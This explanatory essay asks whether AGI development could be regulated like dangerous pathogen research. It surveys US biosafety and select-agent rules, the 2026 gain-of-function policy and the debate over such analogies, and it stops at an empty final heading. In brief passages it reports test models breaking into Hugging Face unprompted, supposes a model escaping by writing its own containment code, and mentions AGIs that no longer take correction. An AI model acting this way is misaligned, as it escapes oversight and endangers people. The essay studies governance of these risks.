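# Can regulation control the development of AGI? The comparison with dangerous pathogens

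## The argument that AGI should be governed like dangerous pathogens

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers and commentators think governments should treat this work much like laboratory research on microbes that could start a pandemic, because both have real benefits but could also badly harm people outside the laboratory. Part of their case is that if the danger comes mostly from careless people, and only rarely from brilliant or malicious ones, ordinary tools such as licences and inspections might prevent much of it.

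The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, defines AGI in nearly the same way, as AI at least as good as a human expert at basically any mental task. This definition excludes physical work and depends only on the system's abilities, not on whether it is conscious or thinks as people do.

Frontier developers are organisations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) until it does well on the tasks its developer sets. Engineers choose how the model learns but do not write its behaviour line by line. Bengio gives this as one reason they struggle to rule out unwanted behaviour in advance.

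By late 2026 the strongest models work as agents, taking actions on computers as well as answering questions. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. They still fall short of professionals on much ordinary paid work, so AGI as defined above has not yet been achieved.

A potential pandemic pathogen is a microbe that is likely to spread widely among people and cause serious illness or death. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger properties, and the controversial experiments make it spread more easily or do more harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an example that did not involve AI: researchers took bird flu viruses, which can kill people, and modified them to spread through airborne droplets. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*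 (2026) reports that since July 2026 the US government has refused to fund the kinds of gain-of-function work that it defines as dangerous.

In laboratories, biosafety covers measures against accidental infection or release, and biosecurity covers measures against theft and deliberate misuse. A sealed room that keeps a virus in is mainly biosafety, while a background check on the person with the key is biosecurity. According to GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, the two overlap in practice, and discussion of AI and biology has focused on misuse and neglected accidents. The argument about AGI, by contrast, is mostly about accidents.

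### Who makes the comparison

The idea predates most of today's frontier AI developers. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a survey of the debate over machines that might outgrow human control, compared AI to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The survey noted that such work costs far less than atomic energy and is easier to misuse, and that the results could be just as catastrophic. Biologists had addressed that worry in 1975 at a conference at Asilomar, in California. By the survey's account, they called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments but also offered safety guidelines and recommended that the research continue, so the precedent was not simply a ban. The survey also used the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who loses control of a powerful force because he is badly trained and irresponsible. The apprentice, who means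 no harm, is an early version of the careless developer in the present argument.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the comparison in terms of what happens after an escape. AI, in his version, is something like an engineered virus: "if it gets out, it gets harder and harder to contain". A virus multiplies as it passes from host to host, and software can multiply as it passes from computer to computer. In both cases the work of containment grows with every copy, so the cheapest time to act is before the first one gets out. (The remark appears in a list of ten analogies for AI risk whose compiler distrusts most of them.)

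Bengio applies the comparison to publication. He asks whether scientists who had the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus should share it with the world. He thinks anyone who finds the answer obvious should pause before saying that developers ought to publish the algorithms and parameters of an AGI. He is referring to the release of open weights, where a developer puts a trained model's parameters online and anyone can copy, run and alter them. The developer can no longer repair a flaw in the copies, and altering a finished model costs little compared with training one. Bengio allowed that open release might, for the time being, do more good than harm to safety, since it lets university researchers study the systems, but he worried about later models.

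Other writers have focused less on the virus than on the rules for handling it. *Catching bugs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines the US programme that oversees select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a government list that only registered laboratories may hold. It looks to biology because regulators there face several of the same problems as regulators of AI: government has too few experts, the risks are hard to forecast, the science moves quickly, and some of the danger may arise during the research itself. A forum post, *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, draws on the manual that US agencies issue for biological laboratories. It suggests that an official assemble experts to write similar guidelines for AI, with comments from businesses and the public, and that AI laboratories adopt the manual's central principle of containment.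 Even *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* acknowledges that such comparisons have "directly inspired policies".

In 2026 the comparison moved into general political commentary. Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) that AI had already had its own "lab leaks". His main example was an incident in July, when two unreleased models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an online machine learning platform, without being told to. Borelli thinks the US government allowed and funded gain-of-function work without adequate safeguards and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He does not want a ban, but he wants the law to require AI companies to report harmful incidents, and federal rules on cyber threats from AI to cover systems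 that a company uses only internally.

In *Regulate or die!*, the medical historian Mark Honigsbaum (2026) wrote that warnings that superintelligent chatbots threaten human existence echo concerns about gain-of-function experiments on pandemic pathogens. He made the comparison in September, in the week when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies called for regulation of their own industry. He declined to judge whether the warnings are overblown, and noted that sceptics suspect talk of danger is good marketing for companies about to sell shares.

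Honigsbaum then devotes most of the essay to the possibility that people will use AI to design new viruses. The hazard in that case is a microbe that AI helped to make, whereas the comparison between AGI and pathogens is about the risk that the AI system itself escapes. A country could solve either problem and still face the other.

The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, retold that year's incidents at AI companies as if each were a virus escaping from a laboratory. In her satire, one laboratory's virus infects a competitor, another turns up in Europe, and the laboratories keep supervising themselves while the public wonders where Congress is. Real virologists, she wrote, answer to their institutions, to local and federal law, and sometimes to international rules, and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. The science writer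 Matt Ridley (2023), in *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI*, had made the opposite complaint, that the world was in a panic about AI and barely discussed regulating risky virology.

### The argument in four premises

Assembled from these writers, the argument runs as follows.

1. An accident in AGI research could harm people far from the developer.
2. The danger begins during research, before anyone sells a product.
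3. The likeliest cause of a disaster is carelessness, rather than exceptional skill or malice.
4. Rules can reach careless actors and change what they do.

Conclusion: regulation can greatly reduce the risk.

In this argument, law is needed because an accident can harm people far from the developer who caused it. A developer who would suffer all the damage would have every reason to prevent it. A pandemic is the standard example of damage that spreads to others. If COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak, which is plausible but unproven, then a research accident has already killed millions of people, as the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) points out in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*. Bengio argues that an AI system smarter than people and outside their control would likewise not stop at a border, and that companies racing to build one treat the risk as an externality, meaning that everybody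 bears it while the companies keep the profit.

Timing matters because so much regulation applies to products. An inspector can test a car before it goes on sale, and until then it endangers few people because it stays in the factory. But a pathogen can escape on any day of an experiment, whether or not the work ever produces a vaccine or a drug, so the laboratory has to monitor things like air pressure throughout. The argument is that an AI model can likewise do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. For instance, a company might let a model help write the security code that confines it, and the model could use that position to escape. If this is right, a rule that takes effect on the day of release comes too late, which is why Borelli wants the rules to cover internal systems.

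A careless actor means no harm but takes too little precaution or underestimates the danger, while a malicious actor intends harm. Sophistication is a separate matter of skill and resources, so a very capable organisation can also be careless. In biology, the premise has a prominent supporter in Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to COVID-19 and has since founded a company to detect biological threats. He said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate programme, rather than a state's decision to attack. That scenario combines carelessness with possible malice, since the release is a mistake but the programme may well have a hostile purpose. For AI, Bengio describes how carelessness could arise among intelligent people with decent motives. Because nobody knows how large the risk is, developers can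 easily persuade themselves that they will find a good enough safety method in time, and profit gives them a reason to want to believe it.

The premise about rules rests on a difference in motive. Someone planning an attack expects to break the law and hides from it, while a careless company does not want an accident. The company also usually has an address, employees, investors and a business to lose, all of which give a regulator leverage. An inspector can point out a precaution that the company overlooked, and the threat of losing a licence can make it adopt one that it knew about but skipped. Compulsory incident reports would let other developers learn from failures that the company might prefer to keep quiet.

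Whether regulation would greatly reduce the total risk, as the conclusion claims, depends on how much of that risk comes from carelessness and how much of the careless part the rules remove. Suppose carelessness accounts for four fifths of the risk and regulation prevents three quarters of careless disasters. The total risk then falls by 60%. If carelessness accounts for only a fifth, the same regulation lowers the total by 15%. Someone can therefore accept that rules work well on careless developers and still doubt that they would greatly reduce the total risk.

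### The pessimistic version

Much the same premises can lead to the gloomier conclusion that rules fail if they miss anyone. If an accident anywhere can harm people everywhere, one laboratory that leaks can cause a disaster even if a hundred others are well run. Carelessness takes no special talent, so more people will be able to cause a disaster as AGI becomes easier to build. Some of them will be in countries without rules, or will work from a downloaded model in a place that no inspector visits.

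Careless developers pose a further difficulty. A developer who underestimates the danger believes the project is safe, and so thinks that a law forbidding dangerous AI does not apply to it. The law therefore gives that developer no reason to stop.

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Steve Byrnes, 2022) considers the remedies this argument seems to require, which are more drastic than licences and inspections. They include forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI, and defending against bad AGIs with friendly ones that no longer take correction from people.

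Some more invented numbers show how far apart the two versions are. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If regulation cuts the risk to 0.2% for nine of them and misses the tenth, the total drops to just under 4%, and the optimist is right to call that a great reduction despite the missed developer. But suppose the unregulated developer is also the most reckless, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Then the total starts at 33% and falls only to 21%. Even in the first case, the unregulated developer, at 2% a year, has about a one in three chance of causing a catastrophe within twenty years, so the pessimist can say that the rules mainly delayed a catastrophe.

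Both camps can accept this arithmetic. They disagree about how dangerous the developers outside the rules would be, and about what people could do with the extra years. Bengio thinks that just lowering the probability of catastrophe would be a win and that nobody should wait for a perfect remedy. But he also writes that long-term safety requires every country to take part, which is most of the pessimists' argument.

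## How research on dangerous pathogens is regulated

Governments have supervised risky biology for about fifty years, which gives some evidence on whether rules influence careless people. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explains that some US rules impose requirements and others only give guidance. Some apply only to select agents or only to federally funded research. Wolinetz (2024), a former official of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, told a Senate committee that this system, though imperfect, is arguably still the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world. International law adds little, since the Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but leaves laboratory safety to each country.

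### The four biosafety levels

The US manual for biological laboratories, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, describes four levels of containment. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, such as the harmless strains of *E. coli* used in teaching. Staff work at an open bench in coats and gloves, disinfect surfaces, wash their hands and do not eat in the room.

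Level 2 is for microbes that cause human disease but pose a moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella*. Staff need training in handling pathogens, and other people must stay out of the laboratory during work. Staff carry out procedures likely to cause splashes or mist inside a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air inward and filters its exhaust.

Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone breathes them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. At this level, all work with open containers takes place in a cabinet. Staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors, and fans pull air from the corridor into the laboratory so that leaked microbes tend to stay inside.

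Level 4 is for exotic microbes, such as the Marburg virus, that often kill and have few or no treatments. Staff either handle them through gloves built into sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. The suits are pressurised, so if one tears, air flows out and keeps microbes from getting in. Staff change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out, and the laboratory filters its exhaust air and sterilises its wastewater.

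Under the manual, a laboratory should choose a biosafety level based on both the microbe and the procedure, because growing a large volume of a bacterium is riskier than looking at a sample of it. The manual is only advice, but it gains legal force when another rule incorporates parts of it or when a funder makes safety a condition of a grant.

NIH does the latter, but its current guidelines cover only research with genetically modified or synthetic material. According to NIH (2026), an institution must immediately report a clear exposure at level 2, and even a possible exposure at levels 3 and 4. It has up to thirty days to report other significant accidents. In August 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would also cover natural disease-causing microbes and require institutions to report every incident at the top two levels. In exchange, low-risk work would face less red tape, according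 to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

### A laboratory in the Federal Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program has more force than the manual, and it applies whether or not the government pays for the research. For example, a private university must register if it wants to study the plague bacterium, one of more than 80 select agents. IAPS describes what registration requires.

The university applies to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which handles agents that threaten people. A branch of the agriculture department handles threats to crops and livestock. The university also appoints a Responsible Official, an employee who answers for compliance. The FBI runs background checks on the university, on that official and on everyone who will work with the bacterium. A public university would be exempt from the check on the institution, because the government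 presumes it already has similar security, but its staff would still need checks. CDC inspectors then visit, and some applicants do not get past this stage.

The university must also write three plans. The security plan covers theft, loss and unauthorised access, the biosafety plan covers staff infections and accidental release, and the incident response plan sets out what to do if something goes wrong. The Responsible Official must rehearse the plans at least once a year. Because plague belongs to the most dangerous tier of select agents, the university must also plan for a failure of its intruder alarms and decide how to report suspicious activity to the police. This process is slow. A senior official at one high-containment laboratory told IAPS that a researcher there expected to wait a year for registration.

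Registration covers only the agents it names, so a university that later wants to study anthrax as well has to apply again. It also needs separate permission for certain experiments, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control.

Inspectors come back every three years to decide whether to renew the registration, and at least once in between, often without warning. They look at the rooms, read the records and interview the staff. They also come after an agent is lost or released, or someone is exposed to it at work. If they find a serious violation, the programme can suspend or revoke the registration, in which case the university must immediately stop using the agent. The university may also face civil or criminal penalties.

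Unannounced inspections seem to work better than scheduled ones. A 2017 survey of about 2,250 violations by Bjork and Sosin, cited by IAPS, found that unannounced inspections turned up more high-risk violations. Two of the three current or former insiders whom IAPS interviewed said that laboratories fudge data and clean up before visits they know about.

The programme's inspectors are government employees rather than outside auditors. Most have advanced degrees in relevant subjects, and most laboratory staff who spoke to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, thought them competent. But one former inspector complained that some colleagues came straight from university and started work after five days of training.

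### What the programme's numbers show

Bill Anderson-Samways and Ashwin Acharya, who wrote the IAPS study in December 2023, collected two main pieces of evidence that the programme works. From 2003 through 2016 it suspended or revoked 10 registrations after serious violations, at a time when about 300 entities were registered. And from 2014 through 2021, laboratories submitted 113 requests to do experiments that might need special permission. The programme decided that 20 of them did, and refused 8 because they could make a human disease harder to control. (The summary of the IAPS study rounds this to about 10 prevented experiments.)

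These figures show at least that the programme uses its powers. Some laboratories passed the background checks and the first inspection but later broke the rules badly enough to lose their registration, which fits the argument's description of professionals as careless. The refusals show that scientists wanted to do experiments that officials considered too dangerous, and that they asked for permission first.

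These figures don't show how many accidents were prevented, because nobody knows whether the ten laboratories would have released anything or whether any of the eight experiments would have ended badly. It is also hard to interpret ten suspensions without knowing how many were warranted. If the programme had about 300 members throughout, it removed one for every 420 laboratory-years. That rate could mean that nearly everyone behaved well, or that inspectors missed or forgave many violations. To measure the programme's effect, one would compare accident rates at similar laboratories with and without it.

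A more specific limitation of the refusals is that they cover only experiments that somebody recognised might need permission. These restricted experiments came from only nine of the 276 entities then registered. A scientist who never noticed the problem would not have sent a request, and the argument's main concern is careless scientists of this kind.

However, the figures leave out laboratories that improved before an inspector had to threaten them, and people who avoided select agents altogether. One former inspector mentioned a professor of infectious diseases who avoids them because of the regulations. Whether that is good or bad depends on what the professor would have done with them. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers reported that the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had used research money for security upgrades. A later literature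 review by Morse found contradictory evidence on whether the programme has held back science.

The record is decent evidence that licensing and inspection reach some careless laboratories, but it is not enough to estimate how much the risk fell.

### The pathogen that is on no list

If a researcher alters an unlisted animal virus until it spreads between mammals through the air, the new virus could be worse than anything on the select agent list. The researcher would still not have to register, because the new virus is not on the list. A list-based rule covers only the dangers that officials had identified when they last updated the list. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this the programme's main weakness, because they expect the worst biological catastrophes to come from engineered pathogens.

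The programme has a few rules that fill gaps in its coverage. For instance, it restricts some experiments that combine parts of the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19. But someone had to think of that combination and list it, and the next dangerous one may involve unlisted viruses.

Even naming a microbe can be difficult, because the boundaries between microbial species are blurred. By 2016, confusion over what the list covered had led to the destruction of microbial collections in thirteen documented cases, according to work by Kalra and Parker that IAPS cites.

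Lists do have advantages. A laboratory usually knows whether it has plague in the freezer, and an inspector does not need to be a leading virologist to check the lock. In a 2009 survey of US biodefence researchers, 41% preferred the clear select agent rules to the manual, which leaves more to judgement. (It is not clear how many of the others actually preferred the manual.)

A risk-based rule applies to whatever a project could cause, so it can cover the altered animal virus, but someone has to predict those effects. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered whether regulators could replace the list with predictions from genetic sequences. It concluded that predictions good enough for regulation were decades, and perhaps more than a century, away. Experts can also disagree about whether an experiment is likely to produce a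 potential pandemic pathogen, and a yes-or-no checklist does not resolve that disagreement.

Canada uses both methods. Anyone who does potentially dangerous pathogen research there, including work on newly engineered pathogens, needs a government licence. The applicant must assess the risks and submit a plan to control them, from designing the research to using or publishing the results. Canada also keeps a list of known dangerous pathogens and regulates those more strictly. The researcher with the animal virus would therefore need a licence before starting, even though the virus is not on any list and even if a private donor were paying.

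Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the Canadian approach is better than the American system, though probably far from perfect. It closes the most obvious gap. But a careless applicant may underestimate the danger in the risk assessment as well as in the laboratory, so officials must be able to tell when an applicant is wrong. Officials who use the select agent list need less expertise because somebody has already decided which agents are dangerous.

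### Gain-of-function policy from 2014 to 2025

The United States has mostly regulated research on engineered pathogens by attaching conditions to federal funding. Its early rules still relied on lists of pathogens and toxins. After experiments that made bird flu spread through the air, the government wrote a policy on "dual-use" research, which is useful work that someone could also use to cause harm. The September 2014 version covered 15 pathogens and toxins, including the bird flu virus and Ebola, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

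A month later, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH lifted the pause three years later, in December 2017, and added another review for proposals to make such viruses more dangerous (The Verge Today, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017).

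COVID-19, and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, led to a broader policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the policy vastly expanded the number of agents and experiments to review. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control of this research, gave the policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that he found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get details of the risky projects.

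The 2024 policy was never properly tested. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to suspend federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it was dropping the 2024 rules and would no longer accept applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH announced in June that it would terminate such projects by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

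Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted, while other experts called its wording vague and far too broad. The suspensions that followed lend some support to that criticism. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science, lists 40 suspended NIH projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so researchers do not usually consider it a likely source of a dangerous outbreak, although an experiment that made it resistant to those antibiotics would be more worrying. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

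### The July 2026 policy

The permanent replacement arrived nearly fifteen months after the order. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It describes itself as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach. In place of named pathogens, it has seven outcomes that an experiment might produce:

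1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life
2. weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
3. helping it resist drugs or other treatments, or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
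7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". One such consequence is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. They also may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, such as China.

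Less clear cases go to review. The lead scientist on every proposal for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether the work might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work out of the banned category. A new federal review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency, or 30 days or less in an emergency or for urgent national security work. Its members include specialists in biosafety, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, although the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it.

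After receiving funding, scientists must keep checking whether their project involves dangerous gain-of-function research. If it unexpectedly looks like it does, they must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Compliance also becomes a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements.

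To catch careless scientists who think the rules do not apply, the policy requires everyone to make the written statement and allows the review body to audit up to a quarter of the statements that answer "no". The select agent programme's figures on restricted experiments had no similar check on people who never asked.

The policy's main limit is that it works by controlling federal money. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must also look for dangerous gain-of-function research in its privately funded projects and report it to the government every year, but the policy only "strongly encourages" the university to develop procedures for stopping it. The policy also encourages companies with no federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that they might otherwise lose eligibility for government money in future. According to a footnote, stopping all such research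 would take a new statute. Until Congress passes one, neither the policy nor the select agent rules will stop a privately funded company from engineering a pathogen that is not a select agent. The select agent rules, which the new policy leaves unchanged, do bind private companies, but they cover only what is on the list.

Purely computational work, such as designing a new virus with an AI model, is also outside the ban unless it involves a country or entity of concern. The policy does apply if a proposal includes plans to make the virus. The White House science office is to bring agencies together to monitor computational work.

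### Too lax or too strict?

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes three principles that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, used to defend the policy: some research is too risky to pursue, all biomedical research must be monitored for risks, and researchers, institutions and funders should be accountable for evaluating and reporting those risks. He also argued that funders would no longer judge the safety of their own projects. This is a reasonable criticism of the older system, in which an agency that wanted a study done could have a large say in whether it was judged safe. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), presents the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

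Lipsitch disagrees that the policy is clear. He told Science that the ways officials could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test vaccines. This changes which species the virus infects, the fifth outcome on the list, so whether the experiment is banned depends on whether it could have significant consequences for society. Committees could decide that almost any respiratory virus meets that condition or that hardly any does, depending on how cautious they are.

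The text is also unclear about whether a sufficiently valuable experiment could be exempt from the ban. Its opening says that the most dangerous research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing potential medical benefits against the harm.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, is harsher than Lipsitch. She thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. That suspicion is hard to test, but she also makes a good practical point, reported in Huxiu's translation, that scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. The policy partly allows for this by excluding outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely. But scientists who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result can still face the five-year penalty, so cautious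 ones may choose a different subject.

The American Society for Microbiology makes a similar complaint. It supports strong oversight but warns that shutting down such broad categories of research would hurt the response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should instead spend on safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The government replies that the policy still allows the development of essential vaccines and drugs. Both sides could be right about particular experiments, since a ban on federal funding can stop both reckless and useful projects.

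Much therefore depends on the guidance that agencies write for their own grants, but the policy gives two deadlines for it. One section allows 120 days and another 180, which, counting from 20 July, means 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. News reports gave mid-November as the expected start of the policy. *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still advised institutions on 24 November to watch for the guidance. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects suspended in 2025 stay suspended until NIH sets its own requirements.

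## Where AI and pathogens are alike and where they differ

The rules for pathogen laboratories are a useful model for AI only if the two hazards share the features that make those rules work. They can differ in other ways. Courts compare cases similarly. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, since the manufacturer could have foreseen the harm and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. Courts extended the principle to an engineering firm whose bad repair work made a lift collapse, but not to a case where a defective crane injured a workman, because he could examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but liability depended on the injured person having had no chance to examine the product.

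The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes these cases and explains why counting similarities doesn't work. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as the relation "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do. An analogy supports a conclusion only if the two things share the property on which that conclusion rests. The philosopher Mary Hesse added that this property should be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and that the two things must not be known to differ in anything essential to that connection.

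A sealed room contains an airborne virus because the air cannot get out. Like a virus, an AI model may be dangerous and easy to copy, but the room would not contain it if a network cable connected it to the outside.

Even a good analogy may only show that an idea is worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic drug made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the drug might also relieve pain as morphine does, and he was right, but it took tests on animals and people to confirm it.

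### Manheim's case against the comparison

The policy researcher David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between biological risk and AI risk are much more compelling than the similarities. He groups the differences under attack surface, mitigation and standards.

An attack surface is the set of points at which something can do harm. Manheim says a pathogen's attack surface is the host's body, which changes little, has evolved defences and has been studied extensively. AI could do harm through computers, courts, politics, infrastructure and the economy as well as through human bodies, and few of these evolved or were built to withstand attack. One commenter objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim replied that much the same reasoning applies to other hosts as to people.

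He is probably right that AI has more ways to do harm than pathogens do. This matters mostly for defence after an escape, since it means that nothing like a vaccine will protect society from AI. It gives no reason to think that laboratory rules would be worse at preventing an AI's escape than a pathogen's, and if anything it makes prevention more important.

Manheim notes that established public health systems and an international ban on biological weapons help mitigate the risks from pathogens, while safeguards for AI are almost entirely theoretical. He puts spending on global health at tens of trillions of dollars a year, and spending on managing the risks of AI at, optimistically, a few tens of millions. The health figure must include a vast amount of ordinary medicine, so the gap in spending on catastrophic risks is much smaller than the millionfold difference between these figures, though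 surely still large.

He also wrote that biology has compulsory disease reporting, known bodies to receive the reports, and clear standards for handling pathogens, while AI had none of these. He admits, though, that laboratories often ignore the weak requirements that apply when the danger is speculative.

Most of these differences are between institutions, not hazards. People who want to govern AGI like pathogens know that AI lacks biology's institutions, which is why they want to build some. Manheim more or less accepts this. He concludes that the differences are a reason for caution but not, on their own, a reason to reject similar approaches.

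He also observes that biologists tend to accept safety standards because the standards protect them too, and this weakens the argument more. A virologist who skips a precaution may be the first person to fall ill. An AI engineer who gives a model too much access to the company's network faces no comparable danger and may finish the work faster. If biosafety rules work on careless people partly because of the personal risk, the same rules would work less well at an AI company, and regulators would have to compensate with inspections and penalties.

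Some of the case is also out of date. Manheim published it on 6 May 2024, when it was unclear what AI companies should report and no body existed to receive the reports. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

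So AI now has reporting duties, a body to receive reports and required standards, which it lacked when Manheim wrote. He also wrote that the field's norms opposed such requirements, which is harder to maintain now that the heads of several AI companies have asked for regulation. But both laws let developers write much of their own safety plan, and neither requires a licence before they start, whereas the select agent rules do. Manheim's point that no international law bans the development of dangerous AI still holds.

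### The dispute over analogies

A commenter on the post called Steve, almost certainly the AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, objected to adding up similarities and subtracting differences. He thought it was meaningless to ask whether the similarities between himself and Manheim were more compelling than the differences without specifying a topic. The two men are nearly identical in a conversation about cardiovascular physiology, but may have little in common in one about films.

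He also worried about how people would use the post. Suppose someone argues against publishing the weights of a superintelligent model by pointing out that nobody should publish an easy recipe for a new pandemic. A critic could cite Manheim's title and declare that biology is nothing like AI, without addressing the point that some information is too dangerous to publish.

Manheim answered that ideal reasoners could keep the similarities and differences apart, but that in practice people weren't doing so. He accepts comparisons that make a specific point, such as that countries will pursue AI, like biological weapons, because it seems powerful, without appreciating the danger if it escapes control. He strongly opposes the general claim that AI needs to be regulated the way pathogens are. He offered to soften the title by adding "often", which Steve thought was an improvement.

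Steve is right about the logic, as the ginger beer cases show. But Manheim's complaint about the slogan "Regulate AI like pathogens" is fair, because the slogan leaves unclear whether to copy the licences, the inspections, the funding ban or the pressurised suits, each of which works for a different reason.

Matthew Barnett makes a broader objection in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), where Carlsmith's remark about an engineered virus appears. He thinks people constantly mistake analogies for evidence. An analogy can give someone a detailed picture of future AI without a credible model behind it, and people tend to pick the analogy that suits them. His example compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming now but tear your face off as an adult. One could also compare it to raising a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-treated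 animal could turn on its owner, but it doesn't show that an AI is likely to.

According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), once people have matched the structure of two things, they tentatively infer that other connected features also match, and then have to check those inferences. Someone who hears that AI is like a virus may also infer that AI mutates, or that only a few specialists would ever want it.

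Recombinant DNA is a reassuring precedent within the comparison with pathogens. Biologists in the 1970s feared it could cause a catastrophe, which never came, though the safety guidelines may deserve some of the credit. Somebody who chose that precedent would worry much less about AI than somebody who chose bird flu. This is why Barnett says that anyone who uses past cases to estimate a probability should look for all the relevant ones. He would rather people dropped most analogies and argued directly about how AI systems work.

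Manheim defended analogies against Barnett less than four months before publishing his own post. He pointed out that the AI systems in question did not exist yet, so Barnett could not examine them directly either. He thought Barnett's "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends was a roundabout form of reasoning by analogy.

That defence was stronger in January 2024 than it is now. AI agents exist and have had accidents, so researchers can study directly whether software containment holds or whether tests reveal dangerous abilities. AGI still doesn't exist, so some guesses about it will rest on comparisons. Experience with pathogens can suggest which rules to consider, but we need evidence about AI to judge whether those rules would work.

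### An escaped virus and a copied model

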